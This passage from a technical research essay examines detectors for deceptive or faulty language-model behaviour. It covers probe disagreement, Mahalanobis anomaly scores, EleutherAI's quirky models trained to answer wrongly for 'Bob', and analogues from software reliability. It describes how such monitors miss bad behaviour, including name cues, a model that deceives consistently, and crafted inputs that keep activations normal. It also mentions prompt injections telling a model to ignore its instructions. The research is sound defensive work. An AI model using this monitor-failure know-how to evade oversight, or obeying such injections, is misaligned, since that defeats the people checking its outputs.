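| OR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 77 | 16,930 |

Correlation on normal inputs affects the OR rule much less than the AND rule. When ρ rises from 0 to 0.3, the OR rule's false flags fall by 15%, while the AND rule's rise about thirtyfold.

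The compute a cascade saves depends on the rule that combines the two detectors. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives formulas for the number of second tests each rule needs. In the example, an AND rule requires running the second detector on only the 10,059 inputs that the first one flags, while an OR rule requires running it on the other 989,941, which saves almost nothing.

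However, a cascade makes the correlation harder to measure. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that when only some patients receive the second test, estimates that ignore this selection are generally biased. A builder could avoid this bias by running both detectors on a random sample of inputs, regardless of the first one's result.

### Comparing rules at the same false alarm rate

A fair test of the rules compares their recall at the same overall false alarm rate. The table does not show which rule is best, because the rules in it produce different numbers of false flags. A builder could also reduce a single alarm's false flags by raising its threshold.

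Suppose both alarms' scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and bad inputs score 2.58 higher on average than normal ones. A threshold that 1% of normal inputs exceed then gives 60% recall, as in the example. If we raise one alarm's threshold until it makes only 100 false flags, it catches 13 bad inputs. The AND rule with independent errors catches 36 for the same number of false flags.

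With ρ = 0.3 on normal inputs, the conclusion reverses. The AND rule makes 3,070 false flags and catches 36 bad inputs if the alarms are independent on bad inputs. A single alarm set to make the same number of false flags catches 44, so the builder would do better to discard the second alarm and raise the threshold on the first. For the AND rule to catch as many, the alarms would also need to be correlated on bad inputs, at about 0.32.

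The best rule also depends on whether a bad input raises both scores or only one. The next table compares the rules after resetting their thresholds to give the stated number of false flags. It assumes that the scores are independent within each group. In the last column, half the bad inputs raise only the disagreement score and half raise only the anomaly score, in each case by 4 standard deviations.

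| Rule | Both scores rise by 2.58; 10,000 false flags | Both scores rise by 2.58; 100 false flags | One score rises by 4; 10,000 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 60 | 13 | 48 |
| OR | 75 | 18 | 92 |
| AND | 82 | 36 | 10 |
| Sum of scores | 91 | 47 | 69 |

At their original thresholds, the OR rule caught more than twice as many bad inputs as the AND rule. At equal false alarm rates, the AND rule catches more when every bad input raises both scores. It does badly when each bad input raises only one score, because the other then exceeds its threshold only by chance.

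If the hybrid detector's two signals usually miss different bad inputs, the last column applies and the OR rule is best. If most bad inputs disturb both signals, adding the scores is better.

### The best way to add two scores

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule with the highest recall at any given false alarm rate ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the pair of scores is among bad inputs than among normal ones. If each bad input raises only one score, the ratio depends mostly on the larger score, so the best rule is close to an OR rule. If the scores are Gaussian with the same variances and correlation in both groups, the best rule uses a weighted sum of the two scores.

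Let each score have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and let r be the correlation between the scores within each group. The separation d is how much higher a score is, on average, for bad inputs than for normal ones. If both scores have the same separation, their sum separates the groups by 2d, and its variance is 2(1 + r). Dividing 2d by the standard deviation gives

D = 2d / √(2(1 + r)) = d√(2/(1 + r)).

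So combining the two scores multiplies the separation by √(2/(1 + r)). The last column below assumes d = 2.58 and a 1% false alarm rate, which give 60% recall with one score alone.

| Correlation r | Gain in separation | Recall after fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 63% |

When alarms are rare, the correlation ρ between them can be low even if the correlation r between their underlying scores is high. For Gaussian scores with thresholds set at a 1% false alarm rate, r = 0.6 gives a ρ of only about 0.18 on normal inputs, and ρ = 0.3 requires an r of about 0.74.

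When the two scores have different separations d₁ and d₂, the best weighted sum has

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r d₁)² / (1 − r²).

The term r d₁ is how much the weaker score would rise on bad inputs just because it is correlated with the stronger one. If the weaker score rises by exactly that much, then r = d₂/d₁ and it adds nothing to the stronger one. For instance, when the correlation is 0.5, a score with a separation of 1 adds nothing to a score with a separation of 2.

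Above that point the formula again predicts a gain, but it gives the weaker score a negative weight. With separations of 2 and 1 and r = 0.9, the best weights are in the ratio 1.1 to −0.8, and D rises from 2 to 2.71. The weaker score then mainly measures noise that the two scores share, and subtracting it removes some of that noise. If the weaker score were probe disagreement, the detector would treat greater disagreement as evidence that the output is trustworthy. I doubt a builder would trust such a weight without bad inputs to check it on.

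Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017) found the same pattern in simulations, reported in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*. They drew two Gaussian predictors of a disease, with separations of 0.5 and 1, and fitted the best combination using labelled cases. As the correlation within each group rose from −0.1 to 0.1 and then 0.2, the combination's AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.777 and 0.770. The formula gives the same three values, since the AUROC of a Gaussian score is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The stronger predictor alone would have an AUROC of 0.760. They also found that the combination's AUROC rose again at very high positive correlations.

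Equal weights, the fallback for a builder with only trusted data, can perform worse than the stronger score alone. With separations of 2 and 1 and r = 0.5, the plain sum has a separation of 1.73, and the AUROC falls from the stronger score's 0.92 to 0.89. With these separations, equal weighting helps only if r is below 0.125.

These formulas are approximate for the detectors described earlier, because a variance among probes and a squared distance both have long upper tails. Bad inputs may also have a different covariance from normal ones, and then the best rule is not a simple weighted sum.

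### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Two detectors can make the same mistakes even if nobody designed them to be alike. Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the output. The hope was that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. (The cost of writing every program several times kept the method mostly to safety-critical systems, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new experiments now that language models write code cheaply.)

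In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

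Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed every one of them too. Version 20 failed 936 tests in all, so if the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Their overlap reached the Fréchet upper bound, but the correlation ρ between their failures was only 0.59. When two failure rates differ, ρ cannot reach 1, even if one program's failures all lie within the other's.

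Some of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and might not extend to others, and they did not conclude that voting was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that majority votes among three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some votes were less reliable than some single programs.

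Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs should fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

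The effect is much larger when failures are rare. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of inputs cause no failures and the rest cause many. A random program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.000034. The correct figure is 0.0037, over a hundred times higher.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. Suppose 1% of normal inputs are harmless but unfamiliar, perhaps because they concern a new topic. Each alarm fires on 55% of the unfamiliar inputs and on about 0.45% of the rest, so its overall false alarm rate is 1%. Within each kind of input the alarms are independent. Yet they coincide on

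0.01 × 0.55² + 0.99 × 0.0045² ≈ 0.0030

of normal inputs, which corresponds to ρ = 0.3. This small group of unfamiliar inputs is enough to produce the roughly 3,000 false flags in the million-input example, and it accounts for more than 99% of them. If the builder could recognise the unfamiliar inputs and set separate thresholds for them, the correlation would disappear.

Bad inputs can also vary in how hard they are to detect. If some produce ordinary-looking activations, both alarms may miss them, and an OR rule will catch fewer bad inputs than it would if the alarms' misses were independent.

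### Detectors built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program came from the same kind of process. A disagreement signal and an anomaly score come from different methods, which may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, then

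P(both fail) = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two will fail together less often than independent detectors would.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, makes the same point about hardware. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two identical pumps and one fails to start. The conditions are probably stressful for that kind of pump, so the other is more likely to fail too. A pump of a different design might work better in those conditions.

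Negative correlation between the alarms would help the hybrid mainly on bad inputs, where it could raise the recall of an OR rule from 84% to 100%. Two independent alarms with 1% false alarm rates already coincide on only 0.01% of normal inputs, so negative correlation could remove at most 100 false flags per million normal inputs.

Different methods may not have this effect, though. Littlewood and colleagues wrote that they saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They also point out that pairing a strong method with a very different but much weaker one can work worse than using two copies of the strong one. A disagreement signal and an anomaly score are usually computed from the same activations, so they are less separate than two pumps of different designs.

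### Harmless plans with unusual reasons

One common cause of false alarms follows from the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection. In the Alignment Research Center's post on the subject, Paul Christiano considers three reasons why a diamond might appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries but a clever defence stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted scenes contain no attempted thefts, the clever defence is also an abnormal reason, and a detector working as intended may give it as high an anomaly score as the tampering.

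This would be a serious limitation, because people want capable AI systems partly to find new solutions. The hybrid avoids it only if harmless new plans do not also make the probes disagree.

With ideal probes, the direct translator and the human simulator should agree when the defence succeeds, because the diamond is really there and the camera shows it. They would disagree if a thief had tampered with the camera.

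| Scene | Anomaly score | Disagreement between ideal probes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | low | low |
| A new defence stops the thief | high | low |
| The thief tampers with the camera | high | high |

An AND rule would flag only the tampering. This is probably the best argument for combining the signals, since disagreement would distinguish harmless novelty from deception, which the anomaly score can't do.

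Christiano's proposed remedy has a similar structure. It uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and examines why their readings agree. In the ordinary scene and in the successful defence, both sensors show that all is well because the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with each sensor, the readings no longer share that cause. Because the remedy compares the causes of the readings rather than the readings themselves, it requires explanations that researchers cannot yet compute for large networks. Comparing probes is much easier, but it works only if the probes respond differently to tampering.

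There are two reasons to doubt that real probes would behave like the ideal ones. One is that the human simulator may give a wrong answer about a new plan even when the plan is harmless. Suppose the defence fills the room with smoke for a minute. A person watching the video might think the diamond is gone, while the direct translator correctly reports that it is safe. Human judgment may differ from the truth for innocent reasons more often as plans become more complicated.

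The other reason is that the trusted data constrain the probes only along directions in which the data vary. Two probes can agree on every trusted statement and still have different weights along directions in which the trusted activations barely vary. A new plan may shift the activations along those directions, and the probes will then disagree for reasons unrelated to truth. A large disagreement between linear probes on one layer also guarantees a large full Mahalanobis distance, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used earlier, so this kind of novelty tends to raise both scores.

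Both alarms would fire together more often on less familiar inputs. Suppose a harmless new kind of input makes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary 50% more in every direction than on trusted data. The average squared distance rises from 4,096 to 9,216, so the anomaly alarm fires almost every time. The disagreement between two probes exceeds its 1% threshold on only about 9% of these inputs, so an AND rule would remove about nine in ten of the anomaly detector's false alarms. If the activations vary three times as much as on trusted data, the disagreement alarm fires on 39% of the inputs, and the AND rule removes only about six in ten.

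Real novelty is unlikely to spread evenly over all directions. If a new topic or language consistently pushes two probes' scores apart, both alarms could fire on nearly every input of that kind, and the AND rule would remove very few false alarms. Testing on held-out statements from familiar topics would not reveal the problem, so a builder would need to run both alarms on harmless inputs from topics, languages and kinds of plan missing from the trusted set, and count how often they fire together.

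## Experiments that run anomaly detection on probe outputs

Researchers have tested Design 2, which runs anomaly detection on the probes' outputs, more directly than the other two designs. Most of the experiments come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and use language models trained to give wrong answers under known conditions.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Alex Mallen and colleagues built 12 sets of two-choice questions for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, on topics including arithmetic, cities, books, science and product reviews. Each question has two labels, one from a character called Alice, who answers correctly, and one from Bob, who follows a fixed but faulty rule. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. He decides whether a city is in the Northern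 hemisphere by checking whether it lies east of Greenwich, which gives the right answer for Oslo and the wrong one for Sydney.

The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on one set at a time. This produced 96 "quirky" models, each meant to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow Bob's rule when it contains Bob.

They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers to easy questions. The truth and the model's learned output coincide on Alice's prompts but can differ on Bob's. On Bob's hard questions, the best type of probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers reached 0.53 on the same questions, and probes trained on correct labels reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. Probes in middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes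 in later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output.

That pattern should suit a detector that uses the probe outputs from all layers together. When Bob is wrong, the middle-layer probes may indicate one answer and the late-layer probes the other, whereas on Alice's questions they should usually agree.

### An AUROC of 0.95

Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the log-odds from all layers, using only Alice's easy questions. They then tested how well the Mahalanobis distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" mean the easiest and hardest quarters of a set, ranked by measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or how few people live in a city.

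The test used hard questions for both Alice and Bob. If Alice's questions had been easy, a detector could have scored well just by distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. The test also resembles the situation in which people would need such a detector, because they can check the model's answers only on easy questions.

The average AUROC over 11 sets was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The researchers left out the set on city populations because all its easy statements were true. AUROC was close to 1 on most sets where the models behaved clearly differently for Alice and Bob. It was lowest on the sets on regional capitals, science questions and book authors, where fine-tuning had changed the models' behaviour less.

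The detectors reached 0.72 to 0.88 on the book authors, even though the model treats Alice and Bob much alike there. They may be detecting the name in the prompt rather than the faulty rule.

### More names, worse detection

Johnston and colleagues also suspected that a detector could succeed by spotting an unfamiliar name, since every trusted prompt had contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob". They replaced the pair with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so every test name was new to the detector.

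On Mistral 7B, with raw activations and the Mahalanobis distance, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition. They made it much worse on many of the other datasets.

EleutherAI also re-ran the original probe-output detector with the new names. The researchers expected little change, since who is speaking shouldn't affect a good probe for the answer, but performance was significantly worse. The 0.95 from the first experiment probably depended heavily on the two names used there.

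### How probe shift works

The researchers then looked for better features. One candidate was probe shift, introduced under Design 2. For a probe at layer i, the calculation has five steps.

1. Train the probe on trusted inputs to predict the model's yes/no answer from the activations at layer i.
2. Run a new input through the model. For each attention head in an earlier layer, compare its output o with its average output ō.
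3. Estimate how much a score s would change if the head had produced its average output instead. The estimate is Δs ≈ (ō − o) · ∂s/∂o, where the gradient ∂s/∂o measures how sensitive the score is to the head's output. Do this once for the model's final answer and once for the probe.
4. Subtract the probe's change from the final answer's change, which gives one number per head.
5. Collect these numbers in a vector and measure how unusual it is compared with the vectors from trusted inputs.

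Suppose that averaging out one head would lower the probe's log-odds by 1.6 but the final answer's log-odds by only 0.2. The probe shift for that head is −0.2 − (−1.6) = 1.4. If the shift averages 0.1 on trusted inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.3, this input is more than four standard deviations above the mean. The probe and the answer seem to depend on different parts of the model, even if they agree on this input. In this respect, probe shift resembles Christiano's idea of asking why two sensors give the same reading.

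EleutherAI describes the feature as a subtraction, whereas Johnston and colleagues describe it as an estimate of how much less accurate the probe becomes. The two descriptions probably refer to the same calculation, because a probe stays accurate if its score and the model's answer change together. Both also report identical scores for Mistral on eight of ten datasets when using the Mahalanobis distance.

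### Probe shift against raw activations

The next table gives average AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues. "Output attribution" applies the same head-by-head calculation to the model's final answer, without a probe. The local outlier factor, an alternative to the Mahalanobis distance, measures whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do.

| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
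|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Output attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Raw activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Output attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

With the Mahalanobis distance, probe shift beats raw activations by 0.030 on Mistral and loses to them by 0.089 on Llama. Comparing probe shift with output attribution is a fairer test of what the probe contributes, and it shows a gain of 0.019 on Mistral and 0.013 on Llama. The Mistral gain accounts for most of the lead over raw activations. On Llama, the loss comes from replacing activations with the effects of attention heads, and adding the probe recovers only a small part of it.

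Probe shift's lead over raw activations on Mistral is fragile. Its average includes the squaring dataset, for which the paper gives no activation result. Without squaring, probe shift averages 0.833 and its lead shrinks to 0.017. In EleutherAI's earlier update, raw activations scored 0.871 and probe shift scored 0.835 on the same nine datasets. Johnston and colleagues do not explain why the activation score later fell to 0.816.

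The averages hide large differences between datasets. On Mistral, with the local outlier factor, probe shift scored 0.887 and raw activations scored 0.513 on natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On product-review sentiment, probe shift scored 0.409 and activations scored 0.658. On Llama, the order for sentiment reversed, with 0.741 for probe shift and 0.488 for activations, so a builder could not have used one model's results to choose the better feature for the other.

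The team also trained a more literal truth probe to tell correct statements from common misconceptions, and used its score directly to flag anomalies. On Mistral, its average AUROC was only 0.642. It scored 0.912 on city populations and 0.842 on hemispheres, but only 0.408 on addition. Such a probe may detect false claims about the world but not wrong sums.

All these detectors used only trusted data to judge each input. When EleutherAI also let them use the unlabelled test inputs, detection on raw activations reached 0.936 on Mistral, and the best probe-shift version reached 0.864. Using the test inputs is realistic when reviewing a stored batch of outputs, but not when the first bad output must be stopped.

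### Arithmetic and everything else

Detection performance depended more on the task than on the choice of features. For each dataset, the table below averages Johnston and colleagues' reported scores across their detectors.

| Datasets | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic sets | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Five other sets | 0.69 | 0.50 |

On Llama, detection outside arithmetic was on average no better than guessing, partly because fine-tuning did not always work. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral failed to learn the quirk on modular addition and book authors, and that Llama failed on science questions, hemispheres and book authors. They dropped these combinations. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* also lists NLI among Llama's failures.

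However, Llama's averages for raw activations match those over all ten datasets, including the science-question and hemisphere sets that the paper lists as dropped. A detector should not be penalised for missing behaviour that the model never learned. If we remove those two sets and NLI, the local outlier factor gives 0.848 for probe shift and 0.843 for raw activations, so the apparent advantage of activations on Llama disappears. With the Mahalanobis distance, the only per-dataset results for probe shift are averages over single layers, and activations still score higher (0.800 against 0.756).

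Most detectors missed the quirks for city populations and sentiment even though Llama had learned them, so failed training does not explain every missed quirk. Science questions had a separate problem on both models. Over 99% of the trusted statements were true and over 99% of the test statements were false, so even Alice's test questions were very different from the trusted data.

The separation between the model's activations for the two groups of names was a better predictor of success. EleutherAI measured this separation as the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, although it was more capable.

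A builder with only trusted data cannot compute this ratio, because it requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour. In the update, the team concluded that models could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

### Layer-by-layer readouts in other work

An earlier experiment used a similar design to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input and meant to override its task. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced a small trained translator for each layer that turns the layer's activations into a prediction of the model's next word. The researchers recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer of Pythia 12B and fitted outlier detectors to these values on normal prompts from nine multiple-choice tasks.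 The injected prompts told the model to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer.

The local outlier factor, applied to these readouts, detected the injections with an AUROC of 1.00 on five tasks. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance, applied to one middle layer's raw activations, did equally well on all five. The readouts gave better results than raw activations on a set of difficult science questions (0.81 against 0.57) but worse results on a set about common-sense judgments of time (at most 0.74 against 1.00). As with the quirky models, a few numbers per layer were sometimes as useful as thousands of activations, but the better choice depended on the task. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reproduced the main findings with translators that need far fewer parameters.

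A lens predicts the model's output, whereas a truth probe is supposed to track the truth even when the output is false. Differences between lens readouts across layers show that the prediction changed during processing, which also happens on harmless inputs.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a different concept, refusal. Its detector measures how closely activations align with a model's "refusal direction" at several layers and token positions, then looks for unusual patterns among the 15 resulting numbers. Because the detector uses only one direction, it can detect inconsistencies between layers but cannot compare different candidate directions for the same concept.

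One reason to read many layers is that a detector tied to a single layer could miss a backdoor. Min and colleagues found that the backdoor signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2. Keenan and colleagues avoided activations altogether, because an attacker can craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to normal. Probe scores share this weakness because they are calculated from activations.

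### Whether disagreement drives the score

None of these experiments measured how much of the detection came from disagreement among probes. The Mahalanobis distance also rises when all the probes become unusually confident together, and the published averages don't separate the two effects.

In a side experiment, Mallen and colleagues tried a variant of the distance. In its usual form, this variant subtracts what each feature would contribute by itself. For two standardised probes with a correlation of 0.9, probe scores of (1, −1) give 18 under the variant, compared with 20 under the original distance. Scores of (1, 1) give −0.95, compared with 1.05. The variant therefore gives a high value when the probes disagree and a slightly negative one when they shift together.

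Average AUROC fell only from 0.90–0.95 to 0.88–0.91, which suggests that much of the signal on most datasets came from conflict between layers. On NLI, however, the score for one type of probe dropped from 0.993 to 0.71. The result comes from the original prompts with two names, and the conflict is between probes of the same type at different layers, not between rival truth features.

EleutherAI also reported detection separately for questions on which Alice and Bob agree and questions on which they differ, and these results suggest the opposite. If the score came from a conflict between the truth and the model's output, detection should be much worse when Bob's rule gives the right answer.

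On eight of Mistral's ten datasets, probe shift with the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.94 when the answers matched and 0.98 when they differed. Conflict improved detection, but most of the performance did not depend on it. On the other two datasets, science questions and sentiment, detection was slightly below chance when the answers matched and far below chance when they differed.

This is reasonable behaviour for a mechanistic anomaly detector, because Bob's rule is a faulty process even when it gives a correct answer. But it makes an alarm weak evidence that the answer is false. The detector may also still be responding to the names. The model has to distinguish Alice-like names from Bob-like ones to behave as trained, so its activations must contain that distinction. On modular addition, Johnston and colleagues found that the detectors could separate the two groups even though Mistral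 had hardly learned to behave differently for them.

Real failures may come without a cue like Bob. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that always uses the same untruthful mechanism, which gives correct answers wherever people can check them. The human simulator from the vault example would be such a model. It would already use the bad mechanism on the trusted data, so a detector looking for a change of process would find none. Truth probes might still start to disagree on questions where human opinion is wrong. Their disagreement could add the most to an anomaly score in this case, but the quirky models cannot be used to test this because they switch to a different process whenever Bob appears.

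## Experiments that use disagreement as the alarm

The quirky-model experiments could not separate disagreement among probes from other unusual patterns in the probes' scores. Other researchers have built alarms from disagreement alone, mostly for image classifiers, gene models and pairs of language models. None of these alarms was based on disagreement among several truth probes inside one language model, so they are only analogous to the hybrid's disagreement signal.

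### Training classifiers to disagree about new inputs

Researchers commonly get several candidates by training the same network repeatedly from different random starting points, but the copies are usually too alike to disagree often. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained five image classifiers this way, varying only the last two layers, and counted how many different answers the five gave for each picture. The average was 1.05 on ordinary pictures and only 1.23 on a collection whose categories were missing from the training data.

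Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, train the copies to disagree. Their motivating example is a hospital that wants to find a new disease among a week's X-rays, where the new cases look much like the known ones. The method has five steps.

1. Train a classifier on labelled examples of the known classes.
2. Collect a batch of unlabelled inputs that may contain both known and new classes.
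3. Choose one known class, give that label to every input in the batch, and fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the original examples plus the batch.
4. Stop the fine-tuning when accuracy on held-out labelled examples is highest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a different class for each copy, then flag new inputs on which the copies disagree.

Disagreement is the average, over all pairs of copies i and j, of the total variation distance

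½ Σ_c |pᵢ(c) − pⱼ(c)|,

where pᵢ(c) is the probability that copy i gives to class c. For truth probes, which have only two classes, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "true".

Suppose three copies each put a probability of 0.9 on a different one of three classes and 0.05 on each of the other two. Their disagreement is 0.85. If all three copies instead give each class a probability of one third, their disagreement is 0. The average prediction is the same in both cases, so an alarm based on the entropy of the average could not distinguish them.

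### Why the training has to stop early

In one experiment, the known classes were photographs of the digits 0 to 4 and the new classes were 5 to 9. Suppose one copy has to label the whole batch "3". It learns this label slowly for a picture of a 1, because the label conflicts with thousands of correctly labelled 1s in the training set. It learns the label quickly for a picture of a 7, because nothing in the training set contradicts it. If training stops after the copies have learned their assigned labels for 7s but before they have learned them for 1s, every copy still recognises a 1, but each gives its own arbitrary label to a 7.

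If training stops too soon, the copies still agree about the 7s and the detector misses them. If it runs too long, the copies also learn the wrong labels for the 1s and disagree about everything, which produces false alarms. Accuracy on held-out examples shows when to stop, because it starts to fall once the copies learn wrong labels for known digits. In this experiment, it started to fall after seven passes through the data. Țifrea and colleagues also proved that a good stopping point exists for a two-layer network, assuming the data form well-separated clusters with few wrong labels in each.

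The gap between the two points narrows when the new classes resemble the known ones. When five CIFAR-10 categories were known and the other five were new, held-out accuracy began to fall before the copies had learned the arbitrary label for all the new pictures, so the ensemble still agreed on some of them.

The method was a clear advance in 2022. The table gives its AUROC with three copies on the hardest tests, where the known and new classes came from the same dataset. The Mahalanobis detector had access to the same unlabelled pictures.

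| Dataset split into known and new classes | Trained disagreement | Ordinary ensemble | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On a benchmark of medical images, the method raised the best average AUROC from 0.85 to 0.91.

The disagreement statistic helped only when training had made the copies diverse. For ordinary ensembles, replacing the entropy of the average prediction with disagreement lowered the mean AUROC over six tests from 0.87 to 0.86. For ensembles trained to disagree, the same change raised it from 0.77 to 0.94.

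### Forced disagreement as another anomaly score

A builder could apply this recipe to truth probes by training one probe to label every unlabelled statement true and another to label every one false, while both fit the trusted set. The training would need early stopping or some other restraint, because a linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 statements unless the activations line up in a special way. With only a few hundred statements, both probes could fit their assigned labels perfectly and disagree about every unlabelled one.

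The unlabelled batch must also contain some of the inputs the detector is meant to find. Țifrea and colleagues say their method is unsuited to real-time detection and to very rare anomalies. If one output in 10,000 is bad, as in the million-input example, a batch of 10,000 would contain about one bad output.

Rubinstein and colleagues need no new examples because they encourage disagreement on training pictures that are hard for the ensemble. One of their five-member ensembles gave an average of 1.36 different answers on ordinary pictures and 4.68 on nature photographs from unfamiliar categories. They also propose a graded score, which takes the highest probability that any member gives each class and averages these over the classes. With two classes, "true" and "false", this score depends only on the gap between the highest and lowest probability of "true", so a single deviant probe can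 raise it.

All these methods train the copies to differ on unfamiliar inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) adapts the idea to models for tabular data, starting from the finding that a model can be made to contradict its own predictions more easily on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. A harmless new topic would probably set off such an alarm too. Forced disagreement may therefore repeat much of what an anomaly score already measures, and the two alarms would share their false positives.

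### Disagreement with a different kind of predictor

Candidates can also differ because they work in different ways. In *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, Gao (2026) studied models that predict how activating two genes together changes the activity of thousands of others. The training data included the effects of activating each gene alone but not the pair. Gao compared each prediction with a baseline that adds the two genes' measured individual effects. "Additive disagreement" is the average absolute difference between the two predictions.

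The main test used GEARS, a neural network that passes information between related genes. The next table shows how well several signals identified the 10% of GEARS predictions with the largest errors.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with the additive baseline | 0.996 |
| Size of the prediction | 0.983 |
| Variance among three retrained copies of GEARS | 0.782 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.418 |

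The Mahalanobis distance probably failed because both genes were familiar and only their combination was new. The three retrained copies of GEARS shared a design flaw, a graph of genes that tend to be active together. Removing that graph cut the model's average error from 0.0336 to 0.0228. The additive baseline doesn't use the graph, but all three copies do, so they could make similar mistakes and still agree.

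This suggests that disagreement is most informative when the candidates track different things. But the 0.996 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only 75 evaluations and the size of the prediction did almost as well without a second predictor. When Gao counted errors only on the 20 genes that changed most in each experiment, the AUROC of additive disagreement fell to 0.619.

The baseline was also more accurate than GEARS in all 75 evaluations. If the baseline's error is b and its disagreement with the model is d, the model's error lies between |d − b| and d + b by the triangle inequality. These limits get tighter as the baseline gets closer to the truth, and if the baseline were perfect, the disagreement would equal the model's error.

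In Gao's results, disagreement with the additive baseline tracked error less closely for ridge regression, a simple linear method, where the baseline was a weaker reference. Ridge regression beat the baseline in 60 of the 75 evaluations, and the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.528, compared with 0.982 for GEARS. Replacing ridge regression's most suspicious predictions with the baseline's raised its average error slightly, from 0.0118 to 0.0122. So the candidates need to differ, and one must stay close to the truth where the other fails.

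### A second language model as the checker

Pairs of language models offer a closer analogue. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let one model answer a question and then measure how improbable a second model finds the answer. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives token t the probability p_t, the score is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t).

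An answer scores 2 if each of its tokens has a probability of 0.5, and 20 if each has a probability of 0.05. The second model needs only one pass over the answer and generates no text.

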